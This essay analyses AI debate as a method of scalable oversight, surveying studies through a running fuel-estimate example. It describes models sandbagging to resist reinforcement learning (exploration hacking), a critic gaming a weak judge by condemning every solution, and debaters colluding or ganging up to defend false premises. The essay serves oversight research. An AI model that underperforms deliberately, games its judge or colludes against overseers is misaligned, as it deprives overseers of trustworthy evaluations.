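Demski compares his game to a repeated prisoner's dilemma when convincing false rebuttals are always available. Each successful attack gives one debater 1 point and takes 2 from the other, so both would do better if neither attacked. Training may not lead them to that arrangement, because it has no step in which the models can negotiate, as people could. It strengthens whatever earned reward. If it credits each statement only with the judge's assessment and the very next reply, it should strengthen attacks, because the benefits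 of mutual restraint come later.

This answer depends on the designer keeping the horizon short. Training that credits a statement with everything that follows could make debaters hold back more, and a capable model might develop longer-term aims that nobody intended. A short horizon also has a drawback, because Bob may need several statements to show that the consumption figure is wrong.

### Debaters who avoid the rewarded move

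Even when exposing a flaw is rewarded, exploration hacking can keep training from reinforcing that behavior. Bob never mentions the fuel log in training, so he never receives the reward for mentioning it and continues to leave it out.

In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models to underperform selectively and found that the models could resist reinforcement learning on biosecurity and AI research tasks while still performing well on related tasks. Current frontier models sometimes reasoned explicitly about suppressing their exploration when they had enough information about their training. Neither experiment involved debate, and the resistant models had been trained to resist, so the results show that the behaviour is possible but not how often it would occur in debaters.

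The safety case by Buhl and colleagues, also posted by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), requires an exploration guarantee, which is evidence that a model isn't missing large rewards by leaving some strategies untried. If a debater deliberately leaves out an objection that would win, it is passing up a strategy that would earn more reward. The developer can look for that lost reward without knowing what the model intends.

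One of their six proposed methods is to train Bob further against a frozen Alice.

1. Train both debaters until their rewards level off.
2. Stop changing Alice and record her average reward.
3. Continue to train Bob against her.
4. Compare Alice's reward with the earlier figure. If it has not fallen much, this is some evidence that she wasn't holding back.

A large fall in Alice's reward would also show that Bob had left good attacks unused. But the check is weak if Bob is the one holding back, because he can avoid mentioning the fuel log in the extra training for the same reason as before. Alice's reward then stays level and the check passes. It also passes if Bob sincerely believes the 50-litre figure. Using another model for the extra training might help with both problems.

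A reward large enough to make exposing a flaw worthwhile also makes it easier to detect when debaters leave flaws unexposed. In the fuel debate with the simple rule, Alice's expected reward would fall by only 0.1 if Bob began to expose the figure. Few debates contain such a flaw, so averaged over thousands of debates, the change would be too small to distinguish from random variation. With the transfer of 0.5, her expected reward would fall by 0.6.

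Another method on the list is to draw many samples from a trusted model and take the best, to estimate how much reward a debater should be able to find. Others are to examine the weights or train a separate model to predict the returns from further exploration. UK AISI expects new techniques for looking inside models to be necessary. It thinks exploration hacking is the main obstacle to reaching a good equilibrium, but describes this view as mostly a hunch. Training could also get stuck at a poor strategy without the debaters intending it.

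### Flaws that a debater suspects but can't find

Ordinary debate fails against an obfuscated argument even when Bob is honest and wants to win. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the smaller numbers into ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Both debaters know from a fast test that the number is not prime, so they know that one of her claims is false. But finding which one would require factoring the number, which is infeasible. If the rules require Bob to identify the false claim, he will almost certainly pick a true one and lose.

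Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change what Bob has to do. Alice, the prover, breaks her argument into claims, and Bob, the estimator, only states how likely each claim is to be true. In outline, the debate works like this:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives a probability that the right answer is yes. Alice receives a small reward if a random draw from Bob's probability agrees with her answer.
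2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then lists subclaims that would settle the question.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other.
4. The protocol draws a set of true and false subclaims from Bob's probabilities and works out what they imply for the main claim. If this differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction that Alice predicted, she gains and Bob loses the same amount. If she predicted the wrong direction, she loses.
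5. Alice chooses one subclaim, which becomes the new main claim, and the process repeats with higher stakes.
6. In the final round, human judgement replaces Bob's estimates.

For each round before the last, the reward is

$$r_k=r^k\,A_k\,(z-\hat p_k).$$

Here $\hat p_k$ is Bob's earlier probability, $z$ is 1 or 0 depending on what the drawn subclaims imply, and $A_k$ is Alice's prediction that $\hat p_k$ is too high ($-1$), about right ($0$) or too low ($+1$). Rounds count down to zero and $r$ is less than 1, so $r^k$ grows as the debate proceeds. Bob therefore loses more when an early lie is later exposed than he gained by telling it.

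Now suppose Alice makes ten claims about the large number and exactly one is false. Bob can give each claim a 90% chance of being true and still be certain that they aren't all true. If Alice can't tell which one is false, she will usually pick a true claim, and Bob's estimate for it will be off by only 0.1. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, his error shrinks to about 0.01. She therefore earns very little, and Bob hasn't had to find the flaw.

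In the fuel debate, the method stops Bob from accepting a conclusion while doubting one of its premises. If he gives "at least 36 days" a 90% chance but the 50 litres only a 50% chance, Alice can earn reward by exploiting the gap. She can also earn reward by exposing a false premise in her own argument. If Bob is confident in the 50-litre premise and she knows it is false, she can call his probability too high, choose that subclaim and let the human judge check the log. But if both believe the premise, Bob gives it a high probability and Alice has no reason to choose it.

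The method also needs arguments whose conclusions don't depend too heavily on any one claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument $\rho$-stable if giving each subclaim a chance $\epsilon$ of being wrong changes the conclusion with probability at most $\rho\epsilon$. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug support it, they remain a majority until a quarter of them turn out to be wrong, so $\rho$ is 4. A proof that needs all 100 of its steps to be correct has a $\rho$ of 100. With three levels of subclaims, training needs on the order of $4^3=64$ debates to get a useful signal for the drug argument, and $100^3$, or a million, for the proof.

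When an honest argument is too delicate, Bob can defeat it by expressing mild doubt about every step. The protocol then rejects a true conclusion, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider the safer mistake. The computation the theorem allows Bob includes a factor of $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims per round. That factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten, so Alice has to keep her lists of subclaims short.

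If the conditions hold, Alice answers nearly all questions correctly at equilibrium. In this equilibrium, Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then finds his best response. The proof shows that a suitable Bob of moderate size exists, but not how to train him, because constructing him requires the right answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected the main theorem in July 2026, after finding an error in how the earlier version defined stability.

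### What happened in training

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train language models in prover-estimator debate, using multiple-choice questions about long passages. The prover and estimator started as copies of a model with 1 billion parameters, and later runs used models with 3 and 8 billion. Larger commercial models judged the final subclaims by majority vote.

The debaters learned very little. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% with no clear upward trend, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. The prover's behaviour barely changed from that of the original model. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the prover's subclaims drifted away from the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator's probabilities stayed near 50% even though it could read the passage.

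Guan and Hou conclude that agents fell into uninformative strategies or exploited the estimator's weaknesses, and that training may be unable to reach an equilibrium that is good in theory. The general point is plausible, but their results show a lack of learning more clearly than exploitation. The smallest model trained for at most 100 rounds, and the prover was updated only every fifth round, so it received at most 20 updates. The estimator's reward depended only on how closely its probabilities matched the commercial models' verdicts. Because this was not the negative of the prover's reward, the experiment did not test the zero-sum game in the theorem.

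Guan and Hou say that their results do not refute the theory, and they did not test obfuscated arguments. Results from models of this size are not enough to support their claim that the failure is structural rather than a matter of scale. The practical lesson is to check that the estimator can judge simple claims before training it against an opponent.

Another training experiment from 2026 had more success, but also a worrying side effect. A proposer solved competition mathematics problems, a critic criticized each solution, and a weaker AI judge accepted or rejected it. The proposer's solutions became more accurate over training. They improved more than when it trained with the judge alone, but less than when it trained directly on the correct answers.

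Meanwhile, the critic learned to condemn every solution in strong language, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. When the critic had two turns, it first agreed with the solution and then attacked it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. A stronger judge also came to reject more correct solutions, but more slowly. The critic earned its reward whenever the judge rejected a solution, whether or not the criticism was true, and it spoke last.

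The result comes from one random seed and one set of problems, so the gain in accuracy needs to be replicated. The critic's behaviour is easier to believe, because it is what we would expect from the reward. The researchers suggest either penalizing the critic heavily for criticisms that the proposer can show to be spurious, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time. The penalty plays the same role as the amount $c$ in the fuel debate, and it also depends on the judge recognizing a bad challenge.

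### Detecting collusion from the record

If rewards fail to prevent collusion, an auditor might still hope to find it in the transcript. *Corruption and Audit in Strategic Argumentation* (Maher, 2020) studies this in a formal game. Two players each hold a private set of arguments and take turns adding some to a common pool. Each move must leave the pool supporting that player's side, and a player who can't do this loses. The players collude by secretly planning their moves so that a chosen player wins.

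Maher gives an example in which the opponent could win by attacking the main claim and then defeating the other player's reply. To let the other player win, the opponent adds an unnecessary argument on her first turn that undermines her own winning response to that reply. An auditor who only checks that players keep going while they have a move would see nothing wrong.

A stricter rule catches this trick by allowing each move to contain only the arguments it needs, so that removing any of them would make the move fail. Maher proves that a player never gains by adding more, so honest players lose nothing under the rule. He also proves that planning a collusive game that satisfies the rule is computationally harder than playing honestly, assuming a widely held conjecture in complexity theory. This deters collusion in general, though a particular game may still be easy to rig.

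No rule of this kind can detect all collusion. In another of Maher's examples, the opponent may choose between two legitimate arguments, and her choice determines who wins. An honest player could choose either, so an auditor can't object if she picks the one that loses. Maher suggests, without proving it, that collusion is detectable exactly when honest play can produce only one winner, because any other result then reveals collusion.

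*Colosseum* (2026) audited groups of language models that were supposed to cooperate, and found that no single signal captured collusion. The models' messages to each other could differ from their actions. Monitoring their private channel and verifying their claims each reduced collusion significantly, but the auditors already knew which models were in the coalition.

In the fuel debate, Bob can legitimately attack either Alice's reserve or her consumption figure. An honest debater who hadn't seen the log would attack the reserve, so the transcript alone can't show that Bob was hiding something. An auditor would need to know that Bob had read the log, which a designer can arrange by planting it, or would have to question him in private afterwards.

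## Fixing positions or letting debaters change them

If Bob learns the true consumption halfway through the debate, the rules determine whether he can change his answer to 22.5 days. Under assigned positions, each debater has one answer to defend and cannot change it. Free revision lets a debater change its answer at any time and for any reason. A designer can instead allow changes only for stated reasons, such as a fact the debater had overlooked.

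| Rule | Both start from 50 litres | Bob starts from 80 litres | Bob reads the log midway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned positions | The judge prefers 36 days to 40 | 22.5 days stays in the debate to the end | Bob can mention the log but must still defend 36 days |
| Free revision | Both probably settle on 36 days | Both may settle on 22.5 days or on 40 | Bob can move to 22.5 days, and Alice can follow |
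| Revision for stated reasons | Both probably settle on 36 days | Both should settle on 22.5 days if Bob can cite the log | Bob moves to 22.5 days and cites the log |

The choice of rule matters when one debater has the right figure, or finds it, and could give it up to agree with the other. No rule helps much if both debaters start from 50 litres and never learn that this is wrong.

### Assigned positions

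Debaters with assigned positions can't copy each other's answers. If Bob is assigned 22.5 days, he still defends it in the last round, however confident Alice sounds, so the judge sees a disagreement. In multi-agent debate, where debaters can change their answers, most of the disagreement can disappear in a single round.

The drawback of fixed positions is that the right answer can't win if no debater starts with it. If the assigned answers are 40 and 36 days, a judge who must pick a winner will pick a wrong answer. Designers can reduce this problem by letting the judge reject both answers and letting debaters concede a premise without giving up their position. Bob could then report the 80 litres and still defend 36 days as the closer answer, if the rewards make that worthwhile.

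On yes-or-no questions, assigning positions can force a debater to look for an error in a premise he accepts, which no other rule here does. Suppose the question is whether the fuel will last 30 days, and both debaters believe it will. If the designer assigns "no" to Bob, pointing to the reserve won't be enough, since even his own estimate was 36 days. He has to question the consumption figure or the contents of the tank. This works only when the designer can list the possible answers in advance, because in an open-ended debate about how long the fuel will last, nobody would think to assign 22.5 days.

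Debaters forced to dissent may argue poorly, however. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, cite a 2025 study by Carro and colleagues which found that AI debaters argue more effectively for what they already believe. They also cite a 2024 report by Rein that models trained on human feedback often refuse to argue for incorrect positions. These tendencies favor the honest side if the debaters' beliefs are mostly true, but the wrong side if they share a false belief. Bob would then argue "no" without conviction, and the judge might take his weak arguments as evidence that "no" is wrong.

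There is some evidence that forced dissent does more harm than good on average. In the experiments in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, two models checked another model's responses for mistakes. The competitive version held a debate on every response, even when both models had initially given the same verdict. Skipping the debate in those cases improved its results, presumably because the models were usually right when they agreed. To catch errors the two models share, a designer could still force dissent in a sample of the cases where they agree and see how often it turns up something the judge can verify.

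### Free revision

Debaters who can change their answers can correct mistakes, but they can also give up correct answers. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured both effects using five copies of GPT-4o and 1,040 multiple-choice questions on which the copies initially disagreed. Each copy answered again under three separate conditions: alone, after seeing the other copies' answers, and after seeing their answers and reasons.

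In 3,277 cases, a copy kept its answer when it reconsidered alone. In 960 of those cases (29.3%), it switched to another copy's answer when it saw the other copies' answers without any reasons. Hao and colleagues call this strict conformity. Of these switches, 295 were from a right answer to a wrong one, 349 were from a wrong answer to the right one, and 316 were from one wrong answer to another. Banning such switches would therefore have prevented 295 errors but also 349 corrections.

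The benefit of letting debaters change positions depends largely on whether any of them has the right answer. Among copies that started wrong and stayed wrong when alone, 49% had no peer with the right answer. When at least one peer was right, copies with a wrong answer switched to the right one about 33% of the time. Copies with a right answer switched to a wrong one about 24% of the time. Both figures are adjusted for how many peers supported the copy's first answer. These models therefore tended to move towards the right answer when someone in the group had it, which is a reason to allow revision. In the fuel debate, revision would help if Bob starts from 80 litres, but not if both debaters start from 50.

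Reading each other's reasons did not improve the debaters' majority vote, which was right on 77.35% of all 4,900 questions both after the full exchange and after reconsidering alone. Compared with reconsidering alone, the exchange corrected 107 majority answers, made another 107 wrong, and used 57% more tokens. Individual accuracy on the disputed questions was higher after the exchange, at 45.9% compared with 42.2%. The debaters were copies of one model and had a single round of discussion, so more varied groups may do better.

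Free revision can also weaken a debater's motive to check anything. Suppose that Alice and Bob can each read the fuel log at a cost of 0.3, and that both receive 1 if their final answer is right. One debater on its own would always read the log, because it would gain 0.7. With two debaters, each would rather let the other read it and then adopt the corrected figure. In the symmetric equilibrium, each reads the log with probability 0.7, since reading it yields 0.7 for certain and waiting yields 1 with probability 0.7. The chance that neither reads it is

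$$0.3\times0.3=0.09.$$

Two debaters would thus miss 9% of the errors that one debater would always have caught. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma.

A penalty for changing one's mind makes the problem worse. If each change of answer reduces a debater's reward by 0.2, a debater who reads the log and corrects its answer ends up with 0.5, and one who waits ends up with 0.8 if the other reads it. Each then reads with probability $0.5/0.8=0.625$, and the chance that neither does rises to 14%. These numbers are invented, and models not trained on such rewards may not behave this way. But an easy remedy is to have each debater finish its checking and commit to an answer before it sees the other's.

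### Rewards for consensus

Some designs go beyond permitting revision and ask the debaters to agree. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* models this by giving both debaters the same utility,

$$u_A=u_B=P(Y_A=Y_B),$$

which is the probability that Alice's answer $Y_A$ matches Bob's answer $Y_B$. The truth doesn't appear in this formula. In the fuel debate, Alice and Bob would earn the full reward by both saying 40 days. If Bob starts with 22.5 days, the quickest way for him to earn it is to drop his figure.

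The analysis includes a proposition about what this costs the judge. Let $X_0$ be the debaters' first answers and reasons, $M$ everything they say in the debate, and $\Phi_\cap(M)$ the part on which they agree. Let $R$ be the lowest error rate that a judge could achieve with the given information. Then

$$R(X_0,\Phi_\cap(M))\ \ge\ R(X_0,M).$$

A judge who sees only the agreed part can't do better than one who sees everything, because discarding part of a message never adds information about the truth. The judge does worse if the discarded disagreements would sometimes have reversed the verdict. If Bob mentions 80 litres and the debaters then leave it out of their joint account, the judge never sees the one statement that could have changed the answer.

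The result is correct but fairly weak. It assumes a judge who uses all information perfectly, whereas a real judge can be worse off after reading more. It also compares the full and filtered versions of the same conversation, so it doesn't show that debaters who seek agreement say less useful things. And when both debaters accept the 50 litres, there is no disagreement to discard, so the two error rates can be equally high.

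The same analysis ranks collaborative debate, in which debaters aim to give the judge new information, at least as high as consensus-seeking debate, and both at least as high as competitive debate. But the comparison is uneven because the analysis defines competitive debate by its worst equilibrium and the other two by their best. In that worst equilibrium, the debaters' statements carry no information, so the judge does as well by ignoring them. The paper acknowledges that competitive debaters may reach an informative equilibrium instead.

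The experiments are more useful than the ranking. The table shows each method's F2 score for finding mistakes in GPT-4's responses, averaged over ten runs. F2 runs from 0 to 100 and penalizes missed mistakes more than false alarms.

| Method | GPT-4o mini with Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o mini with Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini alone | 81.0 | 81.0 |
| Competing for the judge's verdict | 62.1 | 42.9 |
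| Seeking consensus | 82.1 | 76.9 |
| Collaborating | 83.5 | 79.4 |

Llama was nearly as good at this task as GPT-4o mini, and Mistral was much worse. Seeking consensus helped a little with Llama and hurt with Mistral. When the two models disagreed at first, which of them prevailed had little to do with which was right. Collaboration worked better than seeking consensus with both partners, but GPT-4o mini still did worse with Mistral than alone.

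The competitive method did far worse, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of assigned positions. The methods also differed in their instructions, and the competitive debaters had to argue over responses they already agreed on. Skipping those responses narrowed the gap but did not close it.

The collaborative method mixes the rules. Each debater has a verdict to defend, but must also state the opponent's strongest correct point and either adopt it or limit its scope. At the end of each turn, the debater gives its own current verdict and a confidence between 0 and 1. Bob could keep arguing for his assigned answer while telling the judge that he no longer believes it. For him to report 22.5 days in the fuel debate, the designer would have to allow a third answer, since neither he nor Alice was assigned that one.

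### Resolving a disagreement at its crux

Jiang and colleagues propose a more structured form of revision, which they call Disagreement Resolution. It works as follows.

1. Two models answer a question separately. The procedure continues if their answers differ.
2. Each model reads the other's latest answer and reasoning. It lists every conflict between them, such as different numbers or an unstated assumption, and says which side has the stronger argument on each.
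3. From these conflicts it identifies the crux, which is the disputed premise, inference or subquestion that divides them.
4. It updates its confidence, then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. It also gives its revised reasoning and says whether its confidence is low, medium or high.
5. The models repeat steps 2 to 4 until they agree or have taken five turns. A weaker model then judges their final positions.

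If Alice uses 50 litres and Bob uses 80, this procedure directs both to the consumption figure, which anyone can check against the log. That is a real improvement over arguing about the conclusions. But when Alice says 40 days and Bob says 36, the crux is the reserve. The 50 litres is not in conflict, so it never reaches the list, and the debaters agree on 36 days after a careful and irrelevant discussion. Even if Bob then found the right figure, the formal version of the rule would let him choose only between his own answer and Alice's. (The prompt in the experiments is looser and allows any of the listed options.)

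Jiang and colleagues tested only questions that exactly one of the two models answered correctly at first, so the experiment is about keeping or losing a right answer, not about errors both models share from the start. The 620 questions came from three sets of expert-level multiple-choice problems. Judges were right 62.1% of the time after Disagreement Resolution and 49.2% after a debate with assigned positions. Disagreement Resolution did better in 10 of 12 combinations of models, judges and question sets.

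Choosing at random between the two models' first answers would have been right half the time, so the debates with assigned positions did not help these judges on average. Both judges were small, weak models. Always following the stronger model's first answer would have been right 64.6% of the time, slightly more often than Disagreement Resolution. But the procedure did more than let the stronger model win. When Jiang and colleagues rebalanced the questions so that each model was right about half the time, Disagreement Resolution averaged roughly 59% accuracy, compared with 42% for debate.

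Disagreement Resolution also creates shared errors. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 agreed on 365 of 367 questions, and one of the judges, GPT-4o mini, accepted their answer 363 times. Since that judge was right on only 59% of the questions, the models must have agreed on a wrong answer about 40% of the time, even though one of them had always started with the right one. On the hardest set, this happened on about 60% of the questions. Jiang and colleagues call this an agreement trap. They describe the judge as verifying the models' consensus, but a judge that accepts nearly all the agreed answers does little to verify them.

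The models differed greatly in how well they chose when to change their answers. The table gives the share of moves in which a model abandoned its answer, calculated from the frequencies that Jiang and colleagues report.

| Model | Abandoned a right answer | Abandoned a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 87% |
| GLM-4.6 | 59% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 49% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 27% | 48% |

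GPT-4o changed its answer almost every time, whether it was right or wrong, so its agreement gave the judge very little information. Kimi K2 Thinking was much more likely to abandon a wrong answer than a right one. Before deciding whether to allow revision, a designer can use questions with known answers to measure how often a debater abandons right and wrong answers. Allowing revision makes little sense if the debater is as likely to abandon a right answer as a wrong one.

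Jiang and colleagues also prove that their method beats debate for a sufficiently weak judge if the models are well calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence matches how often they are right. Let $\beta$ be the average squared difference between a model's confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If both models score $\beta$ or better, the chance that both end with the right answer is at least

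$$1-8\beta.$$

This bound is informative only if $\beta$ is below 0.125. Averaged over all their moves, the four models scored between about 0.24 and 0.27. Always stating 50% confidence would have scored 0.25, so the models' stated confidence was close to useless overall. Their scores were good (about 0.1) when they ended a turn with the right answer and bad (about 0.5) when they ended it with a wrong one, because they stated high confidence in both cases. The theorem may be relevant to better calibrated models, but it gives no assurance about these four.

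Disagreement Resolution's advantage over debate also depended on the judge. For GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, it gained 6.3 points with the weakest judges but lost 3.7 and 2.8 points with the two stronger groups. Jiang and colleagues suggest that stronger judges can learn something from the conflict itself. Assigned positions are therefore a better choice when the judge can follow the arguments, while revision looks better when the judge would otherwise be guessing.

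### Requiring grounds for a change

A stricter rule requires debaters to give their reasons in a form that someone can check. *The Consistency Illusion* (Wang and Yang, 2026) proposes such a rule for groups of models that answer medical questions. In its example, three models agree that atropine is the right drug for a slow heartbeat with symptoms, but they explain its effect by three incompatible mechanisms. A judge who only counted answers would see unanimous support and miss the contradiction.

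Their Grounded Debate Protocol asks each model for three things:

1. A claim, which must be a single statement that could turn out to be false.
2. A ground, which is a named fact, mechanism or guideline that supports the claim.
3. In the debate round, a stance on a specific claim by another model: agree, disagree or extend. The model must justify its stance in one sentence, and disagreement requires a ground of its own.

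A model may change its answer only if another model has given a more compelling reason or if it finds a factual error in its own reasoning. Under this rule, if Bob starts from 80 litres, he can't give way just because Alice is confident. He has to dispute her consumption figure and cite the fuel log, and she has to respond to the log. If both start from 50 litres, the format doesn't correct the error, but it makes them write down that the figure comes from the manual, which gives the judge a source to check.

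Wang and Yang compared the new format with ordinary debate among three copies of a model on about 1,000 questions. They measured how similar the reasoning was among models that gave the same answer, on a scale where 1 means identical in content. On the first set of questions, similarity fell slightly in ordinary debate, from 0.80 to 0.79, while explicit contradictions became rarer. With the new format, similarity rose from 0.84 to 0.91. The new format also stopped models from adopting the majority's answer without any reasoning. In ordinary debate, this happened in 11 of the 50 correct-answer cases where the models' reasoning aligned least, compared with none under the new format.

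Accuracy did not improve with the format. For one model it was 2.4 points lower on both question sets, and for another it was 6 points lower on 100 questions. None of these differences was statistically significant, and Wang and Yang don't claim that their method improves accuracy. They also stress that aligned reasoning can be incorrect. For example, two debaters who cite the same outdated manual would score very well.

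One of the reported successes may be a drawback when the aim is to avoid shared errors. Wang and Yang count it as a severe failure when models reach the same answer by different but compatible routes. This happened in 23 of the 50 worst-aligned cases on the first question set, and the format eliminated it. But if Alice derives the consumption from the manual and Bob derives it from delivery records, their agreement is stronger evidence than if both use the manual. A designer who wants independent checks should keep the requirement to name a ground, but should not reward debaters for naming the same one.

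However, the format made contradictory premises easier to see. They appeared in 12 of the 50 worst-aligned cases with the format, compared with 2 in ordinary debate. On the second question set, the count rose from 1 to 15. Wang and Yang think vague prose had hidden these contradictions. This is probably the format's most useful effect for a judge, because a contradiction between two stated grounds shows where to check.

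Requiring debaters to have a reason for changing their answers is meant to make them respond to arguments rather than to how many others disagree, but it doesn't ensure that the arguments are good. Hao and colleagues found 487 cases in which a copy of GPT-4o kept its answer on its own and after seeing the others' answers, but changed it after reading their reasons. It moved away from the right answer slightly more often (166 cases) than to it (146), and in the other 175 cases it switched from one wrong answer to another.

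In a separate test, Hao and colleagues showed models a planted wrong answer from a single peer and varied what came with it. They chose cases in which GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead, so the differences between rows matter more than the absolute rates.

| What came with the wrong answer | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| An assertion that it was correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
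| General text that didn't solve the question | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| A plausible false argument about the question | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

The false argument was the most persuasive for all three models. GPT-4o was also more likely to accept the wrong answer when it came with empty text that only resembled reasoning, though the texts also differed in length, which may explain part of the effect. A rule such as "change your answer only for a good reason" leaves the debater to decide which reasons are good, and these debaters were poor at that. The rule is safer if it depends on something outside the argument. In the fuel debate, Bob could change his figure only after quoting a dated log entry and having a program check that the entry exists.

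### Telling debaters not to give in

Designers can also try to make debaters more or less willing to disagree, without restricting what they may do. Jiang and colleagues tested this by telling a model either to seek agreement or to resist it unless the evidence supported a change. On 126 science questions, the judge's accuracy stayed between 66.7% and 68.3%, compared with 67.5% without the instructions. Even the instruction to make the other side feel validated and reach consensus quickly made no real difference. This result may be specific to the two models, one of which already changed its answer at almost every opportunity.

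Hao and colleagues tested an instruction to be independent on the agents most likely to conform. They trained a simple statistical model to predict, using only information from before the discussion, which agents would adopt another's answer, and gave the instruction to the 20% with the highest predicted risk. In that group, changes from right to wrong answers fell by 1.4 percentage points, but changes from wrong to right fell by 2.1 points. Accuracy fell by 0.8 points, with a confidence interval from a loss of 3.5 to a gain of 2.0, so the instruction had no detectable benefit.

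The same kind of instruction worked well when Hao and colleagues used the answer key to choose which agents received it. They selected agents that had started with the right answer and kept it when they reconsidered alone, then gave the instruction to those at the highest risk of conforming. Harmful changes fell by 13.6 points, and accuracy rose by 14.6. The instruction can evidently make a model keep its answer, but it is hard to know which models should do so in an actual debate, where no judge has the answer key.

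A partial check may be enough to decide this in some cases. If Bob says 80 litres and Alice says 50, the designer can tell both to keep their figures until someone has read the log. If nobody ever read the log, the instruction would preserve Alice's error as much as Bob's correction.

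## Adding a third debater or more

When a wrong figure supports both answers in a debate, neither debater gains much by attacking it. A third debater whose answer doesn't depend on the figure has a much better reason to attack it.

### What Carol gains

Suppose Carol has read the fuel log and answers 22.5 days. The judge believes the 50 litres, so her answer looks absurd until she discredits that figure. If the nearest answer wins, she will almost certainly lose by keeping quiet and probably win once the judge accepts the log. Exposing the error therefore raises her expected winnings by nearly the whole prize.

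The judge can also see from her answer that there may be a mistake, even before she has argued for it. A 10% reserve explains the difference between 40 days and 36, but not between 36 and 22.5. A judge who looks for the cause of that second difference will soon get to the consumption figure.

All this assumes that Carol knows something the others don't, or is at least free to say something they can't. If she took the 50-litre figure from the same manual, she will answer about 38 days and join the argument about the reserve. Another copy of the same model will usually do the same, since it has the same beliefs. The incentive still helps when the debaters know different things, because Carol competes for the same prize and needs no special instruction to look for the others' mistakes.

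### A new pair at every step

Irving and colleagues sketched a different way to use more debaters. At step $n$, a new pair of agents, Alice$_n$ and Bob$_n$, make the statements $a_n$ and $b_n$. The judge sees all the statements and decides who won each pair. Within a pair, one agent's gain is the other's loss, so the debate as a whole stays zero-sum.

The advantage is that Alice$_7$ has no motive to defend a lie or an honest mistake by Alice$_2$. In the fuel debate, Alice$_1$ says 40 days and Bob$_1$ says 36. Suppose that Alice$_2$ and Bob$_2$ have both read the log. Each is scored only on whether their statement beats the other's, so neither minds that the 80 litres would refute their predecessor's answer. Each wants to be the one who reports the 80 litres, whereas in the ordinary debate reporting them would have counted against Alice.

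This makes the judge's job harder, because the judge must now say whether a statement in the middle of a debate was good or bad. Irving and colleagues compare this with Go, where an amateur can easily tell who won a game but not which moves were mistakes. In the fuel debate, the judge may not be able to tell whether Bob$_2$ was right to bring up the log until three steps later, when someone establishes that the entries are genuine.

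Games with more than two players are also harder to solve. A computer can find an equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game, given as a table of payoffs, in polynomial time. With more players, the problem belongs to the larger complexity class PPAD, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for it. Irving and colleagues added in 2018 that the most impressive training results had come from zero-sum self-play. They don't mention that every equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game gives a player the same expected payoff, which isn't guaranteed in larger games. With more players, debaters may therefore prefer one equilibrium to another and have a reason to steer towards it.

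Irving and colleagues think the many-player version may be stronger than two-player debate if someone solves these problems. It can reproduce any two-player debate by giving every Alice the same score, and they know of no natural way for two-player debate to reproduce the many-player version. But a common score would bring back Alice$_7$'s motive to defend Alice$_2$. The benefit therefore depends on scoring each step separately, which the judge finds hard to do.

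### How two debaters can gang up on the third

When Alice and Bob are the only players in a zero-sum game, nothing they do can raise their combined payoff. With Carol as a third player,

$$u_A+u_B=-u_C,$$

so Alice and Bob together gain whatever Carol loses.

In an example with invented numbers, three equally good debaters each win a third of their debates, so Alice and Bob together win 0.67 of them. Alice and Bob then start to defend any premise they share. When Carol produces the fuel log, both tell the judge that the log is unreliable and the manual is right. The judge sees two debaters against one and mostly sides with the two. Carol's share of wins falls to 0.10, and Alice and Bob's combined share rises to 0.90.

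Whether the coalition lasts depends on what happens to a member who leaves it. The table gives each debater's average share of wins. (Both concede in the first row, but Carol still wins only a third overall, because in some debates she is the one with the bad premise.)

| When Carol attacks their common premise | Alice | Bob | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice and Bob both concede it | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
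| Alice and Bob both defend it | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Alice defends it and Bob concedes it | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

If Alice defends the premise, Bob does better by defending it too (0.45, against 0.40 for conceding). Because the premise supports both their answers, they can do this without a secret agreement. But if Alice concedes and Bob defends, he gets only 0.15, so he should defend only if he expects Alice to do the same at least roughly four times in five. Copies of one model can probably predict each other that well, which makes the problem worse for identical debaters than for different models.

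A coalition can also form around the truth. If Bob has read the log as well, he and Carol may argue together against Alice, which helps the judge. But two debaters against one look the same to the judge whether the two are right or wrong.

### What could break a coalition

Two proposals are to keep changing who debates whom and to erase the debaters' memory between debates. Both make it harder to trade favours across debates, since Bob can't repay someone he will never meet again or doesn't remember. Neither does much about the coalition in the table, which rewards both members within a single debate. Erasing memory also doesn't change the weights, so if defending common premises won in training, the debaters will keep doing it.

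Rewarding a debater for leaving the coalition gives its members a direct reason to defect. Suppose a debater who concedes a false premise receives a reward taken from one who still defends it. If the reward averages 0.10 per debate, Bob gets 0.50 by conceding alone and 0.45 by defending the premise with Alice. In this example, any reward above 0.05 would be enough to make conceding better for him. Like the transfer for exposing a false premise, the reward keeps the game zero-sum and depends on a judge who can tell false premises from true ones. If the rules forbid Bob to change his answer, he loses more by conceding, so the reward must be larger.

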